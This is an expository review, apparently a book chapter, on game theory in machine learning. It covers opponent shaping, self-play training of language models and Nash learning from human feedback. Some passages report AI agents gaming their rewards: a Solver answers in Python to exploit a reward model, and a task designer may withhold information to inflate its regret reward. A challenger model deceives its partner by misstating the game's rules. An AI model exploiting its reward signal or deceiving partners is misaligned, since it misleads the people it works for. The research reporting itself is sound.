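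In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS mostly defects against naive learners but cooperates with a copy of itself. Naive learners ended up cooperating in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues replayed each lifetime with DUOS using its final policy from the first match on, the naive learners cooperated only 14.1% of the time, so their cooperation depended on how DUOS changed its policy over the lifetime. With a copy of itself, DUOS reached 99.8% cooperation by the final rounds.

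The table gives tournament results, with 0 for the lowest-scoring entrant in each game and 1 for the highest. It lists only the four methods that entered all five games. DUOS used the rule it had learned for the prisoner's dilemma to play Chicken and the coordination game Stag Hunt.

| Method | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Coin Game | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
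| DUOS | 1.000 | 0.841 | 0.829 | 0.727 | 0.680 | 0.815 |
| SHAPER | 0.631 | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.902 | 1.000 | 0.713 |
| M-FOS | 0.583 | 0.646 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.844 | 0.614 |
| Naive learner | 0.150 | 0.000 | 0.868 | 0.637 | 0.302 | 0.391 |

These scores depend on which methods were included. DUOS came first in the prisoner's dilemma although it earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings, because scores are based on the reward a method collects, not its lead over its opponent. In the Coin Game, the only one of the five games that is not a simple matrix game, the search found no shaping. The rule could only rescale an ordinary policy gradient in that game, and it left the gradient almost unchanged.

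In Chicken, the naive learner outscored all three shaping methods in the table. SHAPER and M-FOS had trained against naive learners and drove straight, as if every opponent would give way. DUOS did not give way either, so the three methods mostly crashed into each other. When Lee and colleagues removed SHAPER from the tournament, DUOS's average score rose from 1.52 to 1.81 per round and it moved from third place to first.

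## What happens when the agents are language models?

Language models can write policies as code and help discover learning algorithms, but they can also play the games themselves. A language model's policy gives a probability for every possible reply to a prompt, so its move in a game is a piece of text. The model starts with what it learned from human writing, whereas DeepNash and Ataraxos learned Stratego from self-play alone.

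### Three small games as practice

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's reasoning if a program can check its answers, but people have to supply the problems. A game needs no answer key, because its rules determine the winner. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by self-play, with one model playing both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a negotiation over resources. On each turn the model wrote out its reasoning and then its move, and it received a reward of 1, 0 or −1 when the game ended.

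The learning rule was a simple policy gradient that gave every reply in a game the same credit, which was the final result minus the average result for that side in that game. The two sides need separate averages because many games favour one of them. If the first player averages 0.4 in tic-tac-toe and the second averages −0.4, a win counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without these averages, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its scores on reasoning tests fell.

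Training took 400 steps on eight Nvidia H100 chips. It raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, from 34.0% to 44.5% on eight reasoning benchmarks. The model's score on the AMC-23 mathematics competition rose from 42.4% to 61.6%. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised its average to only 39.7%. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised it to 43.4%.

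Liu and colleagues also trained the model against opponents that never changed. Training collapsed against random play. The model's win rate against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores levelled off early. A model has little left to learn from a fixed opponent once it finds a good response. In self-play, the model won 51% to 52% of games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier. As in rock-paper-scissors, beating an earlier version does not establish overall progress, so the evidence for progress comes from the benchmarks.

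Models already trained to follow instructions or to reason gained much less than Qwen3-4B-Base. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved by 2.0 points, and a model distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model by 1.4. Qwen3-4B-Base had only been trained to continue text, so part of its large gain may come from learning to use abilities it already had.

### How much comes from the games?

Any long practice at working through problems might have a similar effect. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this while also adding more games. In its system, a language model writes new two-player zero-sum games inside templates whose fixed code handles rewards and hidden information. A second model writes each game again from the same description, and the system rejects the game if the two versions ever produce different outcomes. This produced 26 new games. Adding the three from SPIRAL and varying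 the rules, board sizes and notation brought the collection to 336 variants.

The smaller model first learns to imitate a larger one, Qwen3-32B, that plays the games against itself. It then continues training by self-play. There are so many variants that it plays each one only a few times, which makes a running average per game unreliable. GameSmith instead calculates a baseline by combining the results of the other plays of that game in the current batch with a prediction from the game's rules and size. With five plays per game, the two count equally, so if the other four plays average 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3. GameSmith then adjusts the credit for each move using a rough value for the current position.

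As a control, the smaller model learned to imitate the same teacher's solutions to ordinary reasoning problems, using the same amount of training text. The table gives average scores on 13 reasoning benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Imitation, ordinary problems | Imitation, SPIRAL's three games | Imitation, GameSmith games | GameSmith games, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
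| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

For Qwen3-4B-Base, training on ordinary problems produced 15.3 of the 19.4 points that the full method gained, so most of the improvement needed no opponent. For Mistral-Nemo, ordinary problems worked better than the full method. This control had an advantage, since 43% of its data was competition mathematics and its creators kept only solutions that matched known answers. Training on games needs no such answers. However, the control had no reinforcement learning stage, so the last column is not evidence that self-play on games works better than further training on ordinary problems.

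Increasing the number of game families from 4 to 23, while keeping the number of recorded games the same, also raised the average for Qwen3-4B-Base from 59.1 to 63.5.

### A player that sets the tasks

A model can also invent the tasks it trains on. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, turned this into a game between a Challenger that writes an instruction $q$ and a Solver that writes an answer $a$. A separate reward model gives the answer a score $R(q,a)$, which the Solver tries to raise and the Challenger tries to lower:

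$$\min_{\pi_C}\max_{\pi_S}\ \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\pi_C,\ a\sim\pi_S}\big[R(q,a)\big]$$

In self-play, the same model plays both parts. Kuba and colleagues started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and had GPT-4o judge each trained model's answers against the original's. The self-play model won 40.6% of comparisons, and a model trained on an existing set of instructions won 40.9%. A model compared with itself would win a third, lose a third and tie the rest. Training the second model further with self-play raised its win rate to 43.1%. The gains were largest on open-ended conversation, but performance fell on a set of typical chatbot requests.

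The objective is a flawed way to teach because the Challenger gains from any instruction the Solver answers badly, including one nobody could answer well. After 1,000 iterations, it generated a request for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on the air in one scuba tank. A penalty for moving away from the original model at least kept its instructions from turning into meaningless text.

With one reward model, the Solver also learned a shortcut, answering most requests in Python even when that was clearly unhelpful. Kuba and colleagues responded by having the original model grade the quality of each exchange and adding the grade to both players' rewards. This stabilised training, but the game is no longer zero-sum, so the minimax theorem no longer applies.

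*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rewards the task-setter differently. One model writes a training environment as a program, with its own rules and rewards, and also writes a hint. It then plays the environment with and without the hint. The task-setter's reward depends partly on the gap between the two results, which the researchers call regret. There is no gap when the task is impossible, because the hint does not help, or when the model has already mastered it. The other 60% of the reward favours tasks that the model solves between 40% and 60% of the time without the hint.

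Liu and colleagues prove, under idealised assumptions, that in every equilibrium in deterministic policies the model plays optimally without hints on every valid task. In practice, they estimate the gap between performance with and without the hint from 16 plays of each kind, and for the two smaller models in the study the gap was often negative. Each environment in the games experiments needs 80 plays, 16 of them only to measure the effect of the hint.

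The designer also draws on text from a large collection of mathematics and science documents and on a memory of past environments that had large gaps. The table shows the scores after the researchers removed parts of the system. Each score is a 30-billion-parameter model's average over eight benchmarks at its best point in training.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2 |
| Best fixed set of environments | 53.0 |
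| Fixed environments written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| SPADE | 58.3 |
| SPADE without the documents | 53.5 |
| SPADE without the memory | 53.2 |
| SPADE without designer training or memory | 40.5 |

With the documents, the designer varied its tasks and made them harder, whereas without them it once produced the same maze task 41 times in a row. The share of physics environments that stated the governing formula at the start fell from 25% to 5%. That change might partly reflect a designer that withholds information, since doing so would also widen the gap between play with and without the hint. The benchmark gains are better evidence that the tasks taught something. These gains were largest on generated puzzles, at up to 18 points, and were only about 1 point on two mathematics competitions. As in GameSmith, the results show the value of varied, well-chosen practice more clearly than the value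 of competition.

### Preferences that form a cycle

Alignment training uses game theory for a different reason. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns a score $r$ for each answer that best explains their choices. The Bradley–Terry formula links the two:

$$P(y\succ y')=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,r(y')-r(y)}}$$

Here $P(y\succ y')$ is the probability that a person prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$. The formula matches Elo's apart from its scale, so it cannot represent cyclic preferences. Researchers have long disputed whether individuals have such preferences, but a group can have them even when none of its members does.

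*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three answers and three groups of people. Each group has a fixed preference in only one comparison and chooses at random in the other two. The first group, 30% of people, always prefers answer 2 to answer 1. The second, 35%, always prefers answer 1 to answer 3, and the third, also 35%, always prefers answer 3 to answer 2. Across the whole population, people prefer answer 2 to answer 1 $30\%+\tfrac12\times70\%=65\%$ of the time.

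| | Share preferring it to answer 1 | To answer 2 | To answer 3 | Average against the other two | Probability at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | – | 35% | 67.5% | 51.25% | 35% |
| Answer 2 | 65% | – | 32.5% | 48.75% | 35% |
| Answer 3 | 32.5% | 67.5% | – | 50% | 30% |

If annotators compare all pairs equally often, answer 1 gets the highest score. A model that only maximises the score always gives answer 1, even though 65% of people prefer answer 2 to it. If the groups change slightly, to 36%, 32% and 32%, the model switches to always giving answer 2.

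Munos and colleagues replace the score with a preference model, which reads two answers and predicts which one people prefer. They then look for a policy that does best against its strongest rival:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

This is a symmetric two-player game in which the payoffs add up to 1, so von Neumann's theorem applies, and an equilibrium policy is preferable to any other at least half of the time on average. In the example, it gives the three answers with probabilities 35%, 35% and 30%. After the change in the groups, these become 32%, 32% and 36%, so a small change in opinion causes only a small change in the policy. A user may still receive an answer that their group dislikes, because the policy does not depend on the user's group.

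An answer's score depends on which other answers annotators compared it with. If they mostly compared answers 1 and 3, answer 1 would look better than it is. A preference model also avoids this problem because it makes predictions about particular pairs.

### Finding an unbeaten policy

Methods for this game closely resemble regularised self-play. Developers usually want the trained model to stay near a reference model, so they add a KL penalty for each player. The penalised game has a single equilibrium, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies as a quantal response equilibrium. Munos and colleagues train the model against a mixture of its current and initial policies. They prove that the last iterate converges when the policy is a table of probabilities, so the method doesn't need to store past policies.

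Later work has removed some of these limitations. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that the average policy approaches an equilibrium of the game without the penalty. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) extends this result to the last iterate and reports significant improvements in language models. According to *RSPO* (2025), most methods of this kind follow the same algorithm. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) cites variants that use extragradient and optimistic steps, the older remedies for cycling.

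Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse policies with parameters, such as neural networks. Their proof for plain self-play requires a strong enough pull towards the reference model, as in matching pennies. They remove this condition by adding a second pull, towards the result of the previous round, and in practice they use a moving average of past parameters. Their method gave competitive results in language model training. The proofs still assume that the policy's parameters behave regularly, which holds when the policy is a simple table but may not hold for a large network.

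Nobody can compute exploitability exactly in this game. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 pieces, so researchers compare a model with a few chosen rivals. Munos and colleagues tested their models on summaries and used another language model as the judge. Even an exact equilibrium would be unbeatable only according to the learned preference model. If the preference model makes errors, training can lead the language model to exploit them, as happened when the Solver answered in Python.

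### Greedy play in social dilemmas

The two players in the preference game compete to win the same comparison. Language models that act for different people will often have partly shared interests, so it matters what kind of equilibrium training finds. Piche and colleagues trained models from several families as naive learners on three such games, using ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning. One was the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with the actions renamed A and B to keep the models from simply recalling it.

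In the most demanding game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide 10 coins. In each round, each player receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. Each player sends one message and then requests a number of coins. If their requests total more than 10, the game divides the coins in proportion to the requests. If the players tell the truth and the one who values the coins more takes them all, each averages 50 per round. If both always request everything, each gets 5 coins and averages 27.5.

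Every model family ended up playing greedily in all three games. In Trust-and-Split, the agents reported their hands honestly but then requested all the coins. Training each agent on the sum of both players' rewards made the agents cooperate, but a greedy partner could exploit them. Piche and colleagues therefore used Advantage Alignment, which makes an agent favour or hurt its partner according to its own recent results. The table gives average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

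| First agent | Second agent | First agent earns | Second agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Its copy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed rewards | Its copy | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed rewards | Ordinary training | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Its copy | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Ordinary training | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Advantage Alignment needed two additions to work with language models. One was to compare only games that started from the same random seed, so that chance differences in the deal didn't affect the results. The other was to train the agent against stored past versions of itself. Without the shared seeds, the reward in Trust-and-Split fell from 41.3 to 27.0. Without the past versions, agents became greedy in a second game about dividing items. With both additions but without the Advantage Alignment term,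 all runs ended in greedy play, so more practice and varied opponents could not replace the term in these games.

Piche and colleagues then froze agents and trained a new challenger against each. The challenger learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with low reasoning effort, partly by misstating which hand beats which. Against the Advantage Alignment agent, the challenger learned to cooperate. As in Go, a failed attack gives only a lower bound on how exploitable an agent is, and all the challengers used the same training method. The training itself was unreliable. Two of eight runs still ended in greedy play, and all three runs with a different model, Olmo3 7B, broke down and produced malformed text.

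### Language models that shape one another

Garcia Segura and colleagues were the first to test opponent shaping between language-model agents. Both players were Gemma 2 2B, a small model, and each move was a single token, such as C or D. The naive learner saw the previous round and updated its parameters with PPO after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper also saw a count of all earlier outcomes in its prompt, which replaced SHAPER's recurrent memory. It updated only after five episodes, so its reward depended on how the opponent changed in between.

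The table gives average rewards per round after training. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection earns each player 1.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In Stag Hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but each can safely hunt a hare alone. Without a shaper, 90% of runs settled on hunting hares, while all runs with a shaper settled on hunting stags. When the shaper's own payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma were changed so that mutual cooperation had the highest payoff, it led the naive learner to cooperate as well, and the learner earned 2.86 per round. Shaping can therefore help or harm the other agent, depending on the shaper's payoffs.

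The first two results exceed what shaping should achieve against a competent learner. The opponent could have earned at least 1 per round in the prisoner's dilemma by always defecting, and could have broken even in matching pennies by choosing at random. The shaper succeeded because its opponent failed to find these simple strategies. Giving one naive learner a summary of past play was not enough to produce the effect. The shapers also succeeded against opponents with different starting policies, but the study covered only one small model and games with two actions per player. Larger models that can negotiate in ordinary language might be harder to exploit, or better at exploiting others.
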